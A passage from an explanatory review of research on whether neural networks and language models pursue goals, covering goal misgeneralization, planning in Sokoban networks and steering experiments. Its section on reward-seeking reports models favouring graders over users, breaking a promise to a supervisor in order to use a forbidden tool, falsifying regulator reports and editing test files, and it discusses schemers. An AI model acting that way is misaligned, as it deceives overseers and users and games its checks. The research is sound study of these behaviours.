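Another of their games comes closer to testing whether a network pursues something as a means or as an end. The network earned reward by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the network went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it had. A network that pursued keys only as a means to open chests would have had no reason to do either. It may have pursued keys for their own sake, but its attempts to reach the pictures look more like a response to anything key-shaped.

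A network's objective can also depend on details its designers hadn't thought about. Langosco and colleagues trained a network to find a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time.

More varied training reduces the problem. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made a CoinRun network much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that training with coins spread over the last 20% of the level was enough for a network to pursue coins anywhere. The maze network needed more variation, and kept using the cheese's usual location until the cheese had appeared in quite a large region.

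*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why including rare exceptions in training may not be enough to prevent goal misgeneralization. If the coin is somewhere unusual in one level in a thousand, a network that always runs right still earns at least 99.9% of the available reward, so correcting it would barely raise the reward that ordinary training maximizes. The paper proposes training to minimize worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between the reward a policy gets and the best it could have got. Failing in the unusual level then matters however rare that level is, and the paper proves that this kind of training is robust to goal misgeneralization.

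Armstrong and colleagues used their company's proprietary method, which generated two possible goals from unlabelled images of the new levels and let a person choose between them. After further training on the chosen goal, the network got the coin in 71.70% of levels. The network learned this behaviour in the further training, so the result gives little evidence about which goal it pursued before.

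### Redirecting the mouse

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined the internals of one of the mouse networks that Langosco's team had trained. During its training, the cheese had appeared anywhere in a five-by-five region at the top right. The researchers tested the network in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner diverged. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so the cheese clearly influenced where it went.

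Three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the fork, predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the mouse would reach the cheese. The researchers conclude that the network pursues different goals in different contexts. But the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese still helped predict the outcome after they accounted for the walking distance. If an agent is planning a route, the walking distance should matter, not how close the cheese is through a wall. So the sight of nearby cheese may simply have triggered an approach, as the sight of food seemed to do in Hershberger's chicks. Or the network may have used straight-line distance as a rough guide to walking distance.

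Mini and colleagues found 11 channels about halfway through the network that tracked the cheese's location. Each channel is a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that works like a rough map of the maze. The researchers replaced the activity in these channels with activity recorded in another maze. The mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

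They then raised a single number in one of these channels, out of 32,768 numbers at that stage of the network. The mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This didn't always work, and it failed more often for places far from the mouse's usual route to the corner. Changing all 11 channels worked slightly better, and moving the actual cheese worked better still. Other parts of the network must therefore also track the cheese.

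The mouse's behaviour alone showed only that it often ended up at the cheese. The edits show that an internal record of the cheese's location helps to cause the mouse's movements. But the mouse may still be responding to the cheese as a cue rather than pursuing it as a goal. If someone altered a chick's brain so that it saw the food cup on its left, the chick would run left whether or not it represented running as a way to get food.

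The researchers also tried a procedure resembling devaluation. They recorded the network's activity with and without cheese in the same maze, then subtracted the difference from its activity while the mouse was choosing where to go. The mouse became much less likely to head for the cheese. But the subtraction often had the same effect as removing the cheese from the maze, so it may have hidden the cheese from the network rather than made it worthless. Adding the difference did not make the mouse more likely to head for the cheese, so the difference is hard to interpret as a measure of the cheese's value to the network.

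### Learning with fixed weights

The mouse network has no memory, so it can respond only to what is on the screen. A recurrent network carries some of its activity from one step to the next, so it can adapt to events even when its weights are frozen. In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained such a network on many short games of the two-step task, in which unusual transitions can distinguish a planner from a learner that relies on stored values. The network received its last action and last reward as inputs, along with what it could see.

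Each first choice led to its usual place 75% of the time. One place gave a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%, and the better place varied from game to game. The researchers trained the network with a model-free algorithm, then froze its weights. In new games, it behaved like a planner, tending to switch its first choice after an unusual transition had led to a reward. Without the reward as an input, it did no better than chance.

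Wang and Kurth-Nelson (2018) developed this into a theory of the brain, in which dopamine slowly trains the prefrontal cortex to become a fast learning system of its own. In one of their simulations, a network with fixed weights learned faster when rewards were changing quickly than when they were stable. In both cases, its learning rate was orders of magnitude higher than the 0.00005 used to update its weights in training, so the network had acquired a way of learning quite different from the one that trained it.

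A network can behave like a planner on the two-step task without planning, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, citing the simple strategies that Akam and colleagues had described. In Wang's version of the task, the links between choices and places never changed, so a network could succeed by tracking which place was currently better and giving a fixed response for each place.

Later evidence suggests that similar networks infer which place is better. *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?* (Li, 2022) fitted several kinds of model to the choices of recurrent networks. Planning models and models that infer which place is better both fitted well overall, but only the inference models matched the networks' choices from trial to trial. More training brought the networks closer to that strategy. *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning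 Agents?* (2021) similarly found that activity in such networks acts as a running estimate of the hidden situation, and offered this as an explanation of Wang's result.

A network with this strategy isn't goal-directed by the belief criterion, because it doesn't represent what its first choice leads to. It isn't using ordinary stored values either. So model-free training doesn't determine how a network chooses, and even two parts of one network can choose differently. *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks* describes a network with two pathways, one of which was penalised for complexity. On the two-step task, the penalised pathway showed the model-free pattern and the other showed the model-based one.

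### Plans inside a Sokoban network

Better evidence of planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network on Sokoban by model-free reinforcement learning. It solved 99% of new puzzles from the easiest set.

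Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour. A planner should cope with new situations, learn from relatively little data and do better with more time to think. When they made their networks wait for a few steps before moving, the networks solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty puzzles. The puzzle didn't change during the wait, so the networks must have been doing something useful internally. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) found that a much smaller network also gained from extra time. Such networks sometimes pace about, although every step slightly reduces their reward. Pacing gives them time to improve their plans, though an observer might mistake it for confusion.

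Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans in the network's internal activity. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from this activity which way the network would later push a box off each square, and from which side the player would step onto that square. The predictions formed connected paths from boxes to targets and became more accurate when the network had extra computation time. In some puzzles, the network seemed to start with an obvious route, detect that it was blocked and replace it with a longer one.

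The researchers then changed the network's plans, using puzzles they had built with a short route and a long one. They added activity that marked the short route as unused and pointed towards the long one. When they changed the player's route, the network took the long way and still solved the puzzle in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer they edited. When they changed a box's route, the success rate was 56% to 81%. Edits of similar size from untrained probes succeeded in at most about a third of cases on average. The successful edits changed the network's route but not its goal, which is more informative than making the network fail.

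*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of how a similar network plans. The researchers found that 59 of its 96 channels record future moves. A high number at a square in a "right" channel means the network will push a box right when it gets there. When they stopped these channels from carrying information between steps, the network's success rate fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37.

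The network builds a path in several steps:

1. It marks a few moves next to the boxes and the targets.
2. It extends these marks square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The weights that do this encode how each move changes a position.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which travel back along a path and erase it.
4. Where two paths compete, the one with the stronger activity suppresses the other.

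This comes close to meeting the belief criterion, because the network represents where a push will move a box and this representation helps determine what it does. Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the network a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that pursues a goal by its own internal reasoning, and present it as proof that such systems exist.

The claim about reasoning is well supported, but what the network values is less clear. The network usually takes the shorter of two routes because the two ends of that route meet sooner. The numbers in its path channels don't reflect a path's length. The researchers used this knowledge to make the network take the longer of two paths. Because training penalised every step, an observer might have inferred that the network values saving time, which would have predicted its ordinary behaviour correctly but misidentified the cause.

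These experiments also don't test the desire criterion, because the targets never lose their value. A frozen Sokoban network could not detect it if they did. An experimenter could train a new network with red and blue targets and a signal showing which colour currently earns reward, changing the signal only between puzzles. They could then test the network by changing the signal halfway through a puzzle, after the network had formed a plan. If the network abandoned its path to the now worthless target and built one to the other, its planning would depend on the outcome's current value. Training with the signal could also teach the network a separate response to each colour, so the experimenter would still need to check that it was building new paths.

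### Exploring and finding the shortest path

Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, found that networks with the same design differed in a way much like Tolman's distinction between narrow and broad maps. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, only on sequences of moves through four-by-four grids. Each square had an arbitrary two-letter name, which changed from grid to grid.

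One model learned to predict the next step of random walks. A second model received a walk that visited every square once, then had to give the shortest path between two squares. The researchers made a third model by training the second further on random walks of 10 to 50 steps, still asking for the shortest path.

| Model | On its training task | On larger grids |
|---|---|---|
| Explorer | Over 96% correct after 30 steps | 98.3% of next steps correct on a five-by-five grid |
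| Shortest path | 100% | 3.6% of straight paths across a five-by-five grid |
| Shortest path, then random walks | Over 97% | 42.2% of paths on a five-by-five grid |

The scores on larger grids aren't directly comparable, because predicting one valid step is easier than producing a whole path. The evidence from inside the models is more convincing. The researchers erased each model's record of the directions it had been given, such as "north" and "east", at different layers. From the eighth of its 12 layers onwards, the explorer could complete loops of four to 12 steps without this record, so by then it had computed where each square was. Both shortest-path models still depended on the directions at every layer.

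The explorer learned a map without having a destination, much like Tolman and Honzik's unrewarded rats, although the rats also wanted food. Finding a map inside a network is therefore evidence of what it has learned about its environment, not of which goal it pursues. Training on a goal does not always produce narrow knowledge, since the Sokoban networks learned to plan while training for reward. The grids were tiny, and the researchers have not yet explained why the shortest-path models fail.

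### Animal tests in a simulated arena

The Animal-AI environment allows a more direct comparison with animals. Agents look for food in a three-dimensional arena with walls, ramps and transparent barriers. The environment includes versions of detour tasks and of tests for whether an animal remembers hidden objects. In a 2019 competition, researchers trained agents without seeing the tests in advance, which made it harder for an agent to pass with a response learned for one problem.

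In 2022, Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues compared 30 of these agents with 52 children aged six to ten. The agents did about as well as the children at simple navigation, but much worse at detours and at finding food that had gone out of sight. Both groups did badly when they had to use tools. The navigation results suggest that the agents could move around and approach food, so poor control of movement is unlikely to explain all of their failures on detours. They may not have known the way round, or they may have headed straight for food they could see, as an animal does when it bumps into clear plastic. Comparing clear barriers with opaque ones would help to separate these explanations.

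Matteo Mecattaf and colleagues put language models in the same arena in 2024. The models saw images of the arena and replied with commands to move or turn. They solved some of the tasks without special training, but children did better. Those models are now old, and their failures may have come from misreading the images or misjudging distances. Their successes are also weak evidence about implicit objectives, because the models had instructions to get the food.

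## Changing what language models believe an outcome is worth

A language model that writes a correct program may be trying to do what its user wants or to get a high score from its grader, the automated process that marks its work during training. As long as the grader rewards what the user wants, both motives produce the same program and earn the same reward, so more training on such tasks can't separate them.

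*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) is a joint study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. The study calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that the model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. A model that earns high reward without representing a grader doesn't count as reward-seeking.

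Occasionally the two motives visibly conflict. A companion article, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), describes asking a version of OpenAI's o3 model for a random odd number. A stray block of text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number, and answered 4.

Examples like this are hard to turn into a measurement, because a prompt that mentions a conflict between user and grader looks like a test. In one case, a model decided to side with the users because it expected graders to reward that, so a reward-seeker can pass such a test by doing what the user wants. When Højmark and colleagues stated the grader's preferences in the prompt, o3 usually shifted towards those preferences. They had expected the shift to grow during training, but it didn't, so they changed the model's beliefs by fine-tuning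 it on invented documents.

### Opposite beliefs in two copies

The main experiments use trivial features of Python code. A programmer can build a list with a loop or with a one-line expression called a comprehension, and put text in single or double quotes. Neither choice makes the program more correct, so if a model changes its style, it is probably doing so to suit somebody.

The researchers trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. Each copy got about 9,200 documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers, half about the grader and half about the users. The documents described what each party wanted but didn't show AI models adopting a style, because the copies might have imitated those models.

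Both copies then wrote programs, and the researchers compared how often they used comprehensions:

gap = R(grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops) − R(grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions)

R is the proportion of programs with comprehensions. If the first copy uses them in 90% of its programs and the second in 60%, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. A negative gap is in the users' favour. The researchers convert each proportion p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), before averaging over several tasks, because a style that is already common has little room to increase. In log-odds, a rise from 50% to 60% is an increase of 0.4, and a rise from 89% to 99% is an increase of 2.5.

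An earlier version of the experiment changed the model's beliefs about only one party, and it failed. The researchers had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a fictional European law that required comprehensions. The model inferred that the leadership would want to comply with the law, so it used comprehensions. Similarly, a model whose only objective is to help its users might adopt the grader's style because it assumes that users like it too. Teaching the model that users have the opposite preference rules out this explanation.

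The researchers set the grader against OpenAI's leadership and the fictional law, as well as against users. They also set users, the leadership and the law against each other, to see whether a model was just becoming more responsive to authorities in general. They then tested the method on models they had deliberately trained to please one party. On short programming tasks, it identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader, though less than it had before that training. The method therefore seems better at detecting a change in a model's motives than at ranking the parties it tries to please.

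### How closely this matches devaluation

| Outcome devaluation in rats | Experiment with opposite beliefs | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| A rat learns to press a lever for food | Reinforcement learning trains a model on tasks that a grader scores | The experimenters have to guess that the model works for approval |
| Illness makes the food worthless while the lever is absent | Documents change which style earns approval | Approval keeps its value |
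| Control rats acquire an aversion to a different food | A second copy acquires the opposite beliefs | Neither copy keeps its original beliefs |
| The lever returns, but without food | Both copies write programs without learning how a grader judges their style | The task may itself suggest that somebody is grading |
| The experimenter checks that the rat refuses the food | The experimenters ask the model who prefers which style | The answer shows what the model believes, not what it wants |

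The most important difference is in the second row, where approval is worth as much to the model as before but a different action now earns it. This is more like swapping the foods that two levers produce.

The experiment therefore tests the belief criterion more directly than the desire criterion. A model that changes its style to match its new beliefs must connect the style with the grader. It also changes before any grader has rewarded the new style, so a running score of past rewards can't explain the change. The evidence about desire is indirect, since it comes from the fact that a model that didn't care about approval would have no reason to switch. A closer copy of devaluation would leave the model's beliefs about style alone and persuade it that approval had become worthless.

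### What changed during training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints of o3, which are versions of the model saved at different points in its training, here during a stage of reinforcement learning that was meant to improve its abilities and included no safety training. The researchers fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style features, six pairs of parties and two directions of preference. They tested each copy on 14 sets of coding tasks.

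On average, later checkpoints sided more with the grader, whichever party opposed it. For all three pairings with the grader, the researchers estimated a probability of almost exactly 1 that the gap between the two parties grew from the first checkpoint to the last. For the pairings without the grader, the probabilities were 0.62, 0.84 and 0.98, so one of those gaps probably grew too, but the changes were much smaller.

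The results behind the average varied by task. The increase was clear on short programming tasks but much less clear on longer programming exercises. On tasks that combined programming with an ethical dilemma, the gap between grader and users probably shrank. The probabilities also don't account for chance differences between fine-tuning runs, because the researchers made only one copy for each condition. When they repeated one condition five times on a smaller model, using an earlier recipe, the results stayed within six percentage points of each other. But the five runs shared more than 80% of their documents, so runs with separate documents would probably vary more.

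A second experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then got a programming task that it could finish only with a restricted editing tool. To get access, it had to promise a supervisor that it would never use the tool.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
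|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before the fine-tuning, the late checkpoint broke its promise about as often as it did after learning that the grader rewards finishing, so the documents didn't teach it to cheat. It may already have expected graders to reward finished work. It mostly stopped cheating when it learned that the grader rewards honesty. The checkpoints differed similarly in a task where the model could falsify reports to a regulator.

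The honesty documents overlap with the test more than the style documents do. They describe situations where a rule blocks a task, and what happens to an agent that secretly breaks it. A model might learn from them how to behave in such situations, much as a rat that fell ill beside the lever would learn about pressing it. This could inflate the gaps, but it doesn't explain why the same documents affected the late checkpoint so much more than the early one.

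The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks. Both had learned to edit the files that tested their programs. In the model based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original model. These figures are averages over the three parties that opposed the grader and cover only the use of comprehensions in short programming tasks. In the model based on Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 points to 15.

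The gpt-oss result is good evidence that the model had learned something beyond a few specific tricks. If training had taught it only to tamper with test files, new information about the grader would not be expected to change how it built its lists. The smaller change in the Kimi model fits Redwood Research's impression that it had learned less thoroughly from the training.

### Whether the beliefs took hold

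If a model doesn't change its behaviour, it may not aim to satisfy the grader, or it may not have learned what the documents were meant to teach. All four o3 checkpoints identified the grader's preferences almost perfectly and usually identified the other party's correctly.

One of the deliberately trained models did worse. Højmark and colleagues had trained it to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that the fictional law required comprehensions and the leadership wanted loops. When they asked what the law required, it was right only 27% of the time. A copy given only the documents about the law was right every time, so the documents weren't the cause. In a closer analysis of 312 answers about the law, the model recalled both preferences correctly in 18% of them but still answered with the leadership's. A manipulation check should be independent of the motive the experiment measures,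 but here the motive affected the model's answers to the check.

A model can also learn a fact but fail to recall it when it is relevant. The researchers examined the responses with the longest reasoning on ten of the 14 sets of tasks. The early checkpoint mentioned the invented preferences in about 1% of these responses, and the late checkpoint did so in about 11%. The late checkpoint might therefore have followed the grader's preferences more often only because it recalled the documents more often.

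To check this, the researchers kept only the responses in which a model had correctly recalled somebody's preference. The average gap still grew, but the filter left at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's responses on each of those ten sets, so the comparison rests on very little data. The filter may also remove part of the effect the researchers wanted to measure. When the models mentioned anyone's preferences, they were almost always the grader's, and a model that cares about its grader is likely to think about it more.

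The models also didn't seem to detect that the information was false. The researchers searched about 80,000 responses for signs of suspicion and found only one in which a model raised the possibility that the information about the grader might be a trick. This is somewhat reassuring, but a model may have suspicions that don't appear in its responses.

Fine-tuning can also weaken the motive it is meant to reveal. Before fine-tuning on the invented documents, each of the deliberately trained models sided with its chosen party in about 70% of a separate set of conflicts. Afterwards, each did so in 37% to 46% of them. The copies the researchers tested therefore differed from the originals in more than their beliefs about style.

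### Compliance, good advice and approval

A tendency to obey any authority described in its training documents could make a model follow the grader, but this probably doesn't explain the trend in o3. If o3 had only become more obedient, it should also have become more responsive when the documents left out the grader and set users against the law, or the law against OpenAI's leadership, but it did not.

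The model may also be treating the grader as an expert, which is harder to rule out. Some of the documents describe comprehensions as a sign of skill in Python and report that programs containing them pass more quality checks. A model that wants to write good code could take this as advice and weigh it above the preferences of users or executives. Højmark and colleagues raise the related possibility that a model that knows more about programming might find the grader more relevant to code than the other parties. They suggest testing cases where the grader disagrees with Python's official style guide, but haven't yet done so. If the model still sided with the grader, respect for expertise would be a less likely explanation. The broken promises are already difficult to explain this way, because the model had told its supervisor that it wouldn't use the tool.

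Even if the model does want approval, it may want it for different reasons. It might value approval for itself, or use it to avoid further changes to its weights or to gain influence later. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking, because both lead a model to follow the grader while the grader is watching. The model might also have learned a general rule of doing whatever graders prefer, and keep to it whatever approval is worth. Two further changes in belief could help to separate these possibilities:

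| Why the model follows the grader | If approval no longer led to anything else | If every program got full approval, whatever its style |
|---|---|---|
| It values approval for itself | It would continue | It would stop |
| It uses approval to get something else | It would stop | It would stop |
| It follows a learned rule | It would continue | It would continue |

These predictions assume that the model believes what it has learned and has no other reason to prefer the grader's style. The last column covers the case where the grader still has a favourite style but no longer marks programs down for not following it.

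Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that the reasons to expect reward-seeking are also reasons to expect several other similar motives, which would have served a model equally well in training. For example, one model might seek a high total reward for the whole task, while another might seek only the reward that follows its current action. If the only reward comes at the end of the task, the two models should behave identically.

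A model that pursues the highest total reward and one that pursues only the reward following its current action could choose differently if rewards came at several points. Suppose a model has already earned 5 points and can now either earn 1 more, or earn 3 by doing something that cancels the first 5. The first kind of model would take the 1 point and finish with 6. The second would take the 3 points and finish with 3.

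A third kind of model pursues continued use by developers, even if it has to give up reward. A fourth, usually called a schemer, pursues the influence that comes with being used as a means to some further goal. In Højmark's experiment, either might copy the grader's style because a high score makes developers more likely to keep the model.

Redwood Research describes an "honest test" that could separate some of these motives. Developers would put a model on an isolated computer, give it real control over its own training, and tell it truthfully what they were doing. A model that wanted only reward on the current task should set its reward to the maximum, even if developers would then refuse to use it, while one that wanted to stay in use should leave the reward alone. But the model might not believe the offer, and training it to behave well in such tests might only teach it to distrust them.

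### Making an internal state good or bad

All these experiments change what a model believes. A rat that falls ill after eating a food also comes to dislike the food itself, and until recently there was no obvious way to do anything similar to a language model. Berg and Kaiser (2026) come close in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, where valence means how good or bad a state is. They recorded a model's internal activity as it read passages about pleasant and unpleasant states, then used the difference between the two to build a pattern they could add to or subtract from the model's activity, a technique called steering.

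In one experiment, a model wrote short descriptions of two places with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, visiting each six times. The researchers steered the model during its visits to one zone but not the other, then turned the steering off and asked it to choose a zone to continue in. Positive steering made the model favour the steered zone, and negative steering made it favour the other. But negative steering also made the descriptions gloomy, so the model could have avoided the steered zone just because of what it had written.

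Berg and Kaiser therefore had the model write all its descriptions without steering. They then fed the same text back through the model and steered it only while it processed the passages about one zone. When the model chose, the steering was off and the text was identical in all conditions. The conditions differed only in the results of earlier computations, which a language model stores as it reads and reuses later.

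The steering still affected the choice in five of the seven models, and stronger steering had a larger effect. In those five, the effect reversed when the models were asked which zone to avoid, so the steering hadn't simply made one name more likely. Random patterns of the same strength had much smaller effects. The researchers measured how much probability the model gave to each name, so some of these effects may have been too small to change its actual answer.

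This shows that something that doesn't appear in the text can change what a model favours, as illness can change a rat's taste for a food. But the experiment is more like the one with the salt-deprived rats and the stick than a full devaluation experiment, because the model never learned an action that produces the pleasant or unpleasant state.

The model may not have been choosing based on its own state. In another version, the text described visits by a person called Maya. Steering the passages about her visits affected the model's choice about as much as steering the passages about its own visits. The steering also changed the model's prediction of what someone called Sam, who had never been to either zone, would choose. Berg and Kaiser conclude that the steering mainly gives the zone a value that applies to anyone who might choose it.

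In their last experiment, one model could take an action that had a consequence. They steered OLMo-2-32B without telling it what the steering did, and gave it a tool that would turn the steering off. It used the tool on about 35% of turns under strong negative steering, 21% under weaker negative steering, about 7% under steering with random patterns, and 4% to 5% under positive steering. It also had a tool to give itself positive steering, which it rarely used.

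This is better evidence of acting for an outcome, since the model had been told that the tool would remove the change. However, the steering also affected what the model wrote, and gloomy text might prompt it to use the tool whether or not doing so helps. An experimenter could tell the model that the tool no longer works and show it that the steering continues. If the model had been using the tool to end the unpleasant state, it should then stop using it.

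*Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) reviews three studies that claimed to find states in language models that work like pleasure, pain or emotion. Williams argues that the studies don't adequately distinguish such states from preferences, judgements about what is good, beliefs about what someone else feels, or role-play. In one study, models read transcripts presented as their own past conversations and said which had made them happier. A model could answer by judging which conversation was nicer, without having been in a better state during it. The results with Maya and Sam suggest that Berg and Kaiser's experiment is open to the same objection.

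Williams ends by sketching experiments that would test valence more directly. Learning seems a good place to look, because a good or bad experience should change what an animal later does to get or avoid it. Berg and Kaiser's method could be adapted for this. A model would first learn that two commands produce different made-up words. The experimenters would then steer it negatively while it read the first command's word, with neither command available. With the steering off, they would then let it choose a command without showing it the result. If it avoided the first command, it would have combined what it had learned about the command with the new value of the word, as a rat does after illness. This would be evidence that the model acts on an outcome's current value, but it wouldn't show that the model feels anything.

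### Paying for a preference

Another approach is to put a price on what a model says it likes. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) first asked three of Anthropic's Claude models what they would most like to talk about. The researchers then let each model explore four virtual rooms containing letters for it to answer. One room had letters about its favourite topics, and the others had programming problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model.

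In one set of sessions, each model could explore freely. In a second, it got 200 coins after reading four letters and had to pay to enter a room. The favourite room cost 20 coins, the programming and repetitive rooms 10 each, and the room with criticism 2. In a third, entering a room earned coins instead. The favourite room paid the least and the room with criticism paid the most.

Over 90 sessions, the models' stated preferences correlated with their choices, though more strongly in some models and conditions than in others. A model that pays more for its favourite topics is doing more than repeating an answer, but developers may have trained it to present itself as interested in certain topics, and that training could explain both its answers and its choices. A model that turns down 20 coins for reading criticism may have a strong aversion to criticism, or the coins may have no value to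 it. An experimenter could test these explanations by letting the model spend the coins on something it had already chosen in other sessions.

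## Language-model agents when the environment changes

Researchers can also write an experiment out as text, let a language model act in it, and change something partway through. The weights stay fixed, so the model can adapt only by using what it reads. In most of these experiments, researchers tell the model what to aim for, so the results are better evidence of how well it connects actions with outcomes than of any implicit objective.

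### Two-step tasks and revaluation in text

*Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (Binz and Schulz, 2023) treated an early OpenAI model, GPT-3, as a participant in psychological experiments. Binz and Schulz started with well-known puzzles. In one, the participant sees four cards showing A, K, 4 and 7 and must choose which to turn over to test the rule that a vowel always has an even number on the back. GPT-3 correctly chose A and 7. When they listed the same cards as 4, 7, A and K, it chose A and K, so it may only have remembered the puzzle from its training text. They therefore also used tasks with new details generated by a program. GPT-3 showed signs of model-based learning in these tasks but failed badly at causal reasoning.

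In *CogBench*, Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024) gave the two-step task to 35 language models. Larger models were more model-based than smaller ones, and GPT-4 was considerably more so than people. But Akam and colleagues showed that a learner can produce much the same pattern by following a fixed rule based on where it ended up last time and whether it was rewarded. A language model has the whole history of the game in its context, so it could easily find such a rule. It may also have read about the task, which is famous, and generating new numbers doesn't disguise the task's structure.

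Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, examined Llama 3 70B's internal activity as it played a simpler version of the game, in which each choice always led to the same place. A learner with stored values fitted the model's choices better than one that used only immediate reward or one that repeated past choices. The researchers did not fit a planner, which would eventually make the same choices in such a predictable game. They also found an internal feature that resembled a prediction error and jumped when rewards or links changed midway. Switching it off made the model play worse, which is good evidence that the model used something like an error signal. But planners also need to detect unexpected outcomes, so this result does not rule out planning.

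Revaluation tests are better at separating these possibilities. Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023) wrote such tests for eight models of the time in *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval*. In one version, a lobby leads to rooms 1 and 2. Room 1 leads through room 3 to a chest with $10 in room 5, and room 2 leads through room 4 to a chest with $50 in room 6. The prompt then puts the model in rooms 3 and 4, where it finds either that room 5 now holds $100 or that rooms 3 and 4 have swapped destinations. Back in the lobby, the model has to choose the room that leads to the most money.

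In both tests, the right answer changes from room 2 to room 1, so a model that switched its answer whenever it read about a change would pass. The shortcut question adds a room 7 that leads straight to the $50, but it is flawed because the old route still leads to the same $50 and the question is only about money.

| Average score (1 is perfect) | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Claude 1 | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
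| Best route, before any change | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| After rewards change | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| After links change | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| Shortcut | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.11 |
| Detour | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.19 |

Momennejad and colleagues conclude that the models couldn't reliably plan. In the more tangled layouts, GPT-4 could list which rooms were connected but still invented doors and went round in loops. The models did about equally badly before and after the change, whereas a habitual learner should do well before it and badly after, so the scores don't look like habit. GPT-4's score did fall to 0.21 after one kind of reward change, which required a whole new policy, but the averages mix different layouts, so it's hard to say why.

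These models are long out of date, and later tests have been more demanding. *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?* (2024) shows a model a roundabout walk to a goal, asks for a shorter route that it has not been shown, and penalises unnecessary steps, which fixes the problem with the room 7 question. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, found that when fog hid parts of a grid, even GPT-5.1-Thinking retraced its steps needlessly and walked towards known dead ends. Its reasoning dealt almost entirely with the next step and hardly ever with where it had been. They attribute these failures to a lack of suitable training, which seems a more likely explanation than the model not pursuing the goal.

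*Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology* (2026) claims to have found Tolman's latent learning in language models. The models first trained on their own ungraded answers, then improved further once rewards began. The comparison with rats is loose, because Tolman and Honzik's unrewarded rats were learning about a maze, while this training only makes a model's existing answers more probable. The training is closer to the theory that repetition strengthens a habit without any reward.

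### Tools that silently stop working

*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) adapts a test in which people sort cards by a rule that changes without warning. The agent has three groups of tools for scheduling meetings. All three do the same job, but only one group works at a time. The tools' names and descriptions don't indicate which group works, and a call to any other group returns only a failure message.

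Each run lasted up to 90 turns. Group A worked for the first 15 turns and group B for the next 25. Ye then saved the session and continued it in three ways: A worked again, C worked for the first time, or B went on working as a control. The first two branches split again after turn 65. Ye ran the whole procedure 16 times with each of the four models.

| Model | Stretches after a possible change in which it used the same groups every turn | Tasks completed if B went on working | Tasks completed if C took over |
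|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9% | 98% | 87% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 94% | 66% |
| MiMo V2.5 | 66% | 100% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 66% | 80% | 39% |

GPT-5.5 was the least rigid and coped best with the new group. Yet it scored poorly on Ye's main measure because, although it usually called the working group, it called others as well. The measure multiplies the shares of calls that went to the working group after each change, so an agent that makes half its calls to the working group in each of two stretches scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, even if it finishes every task.

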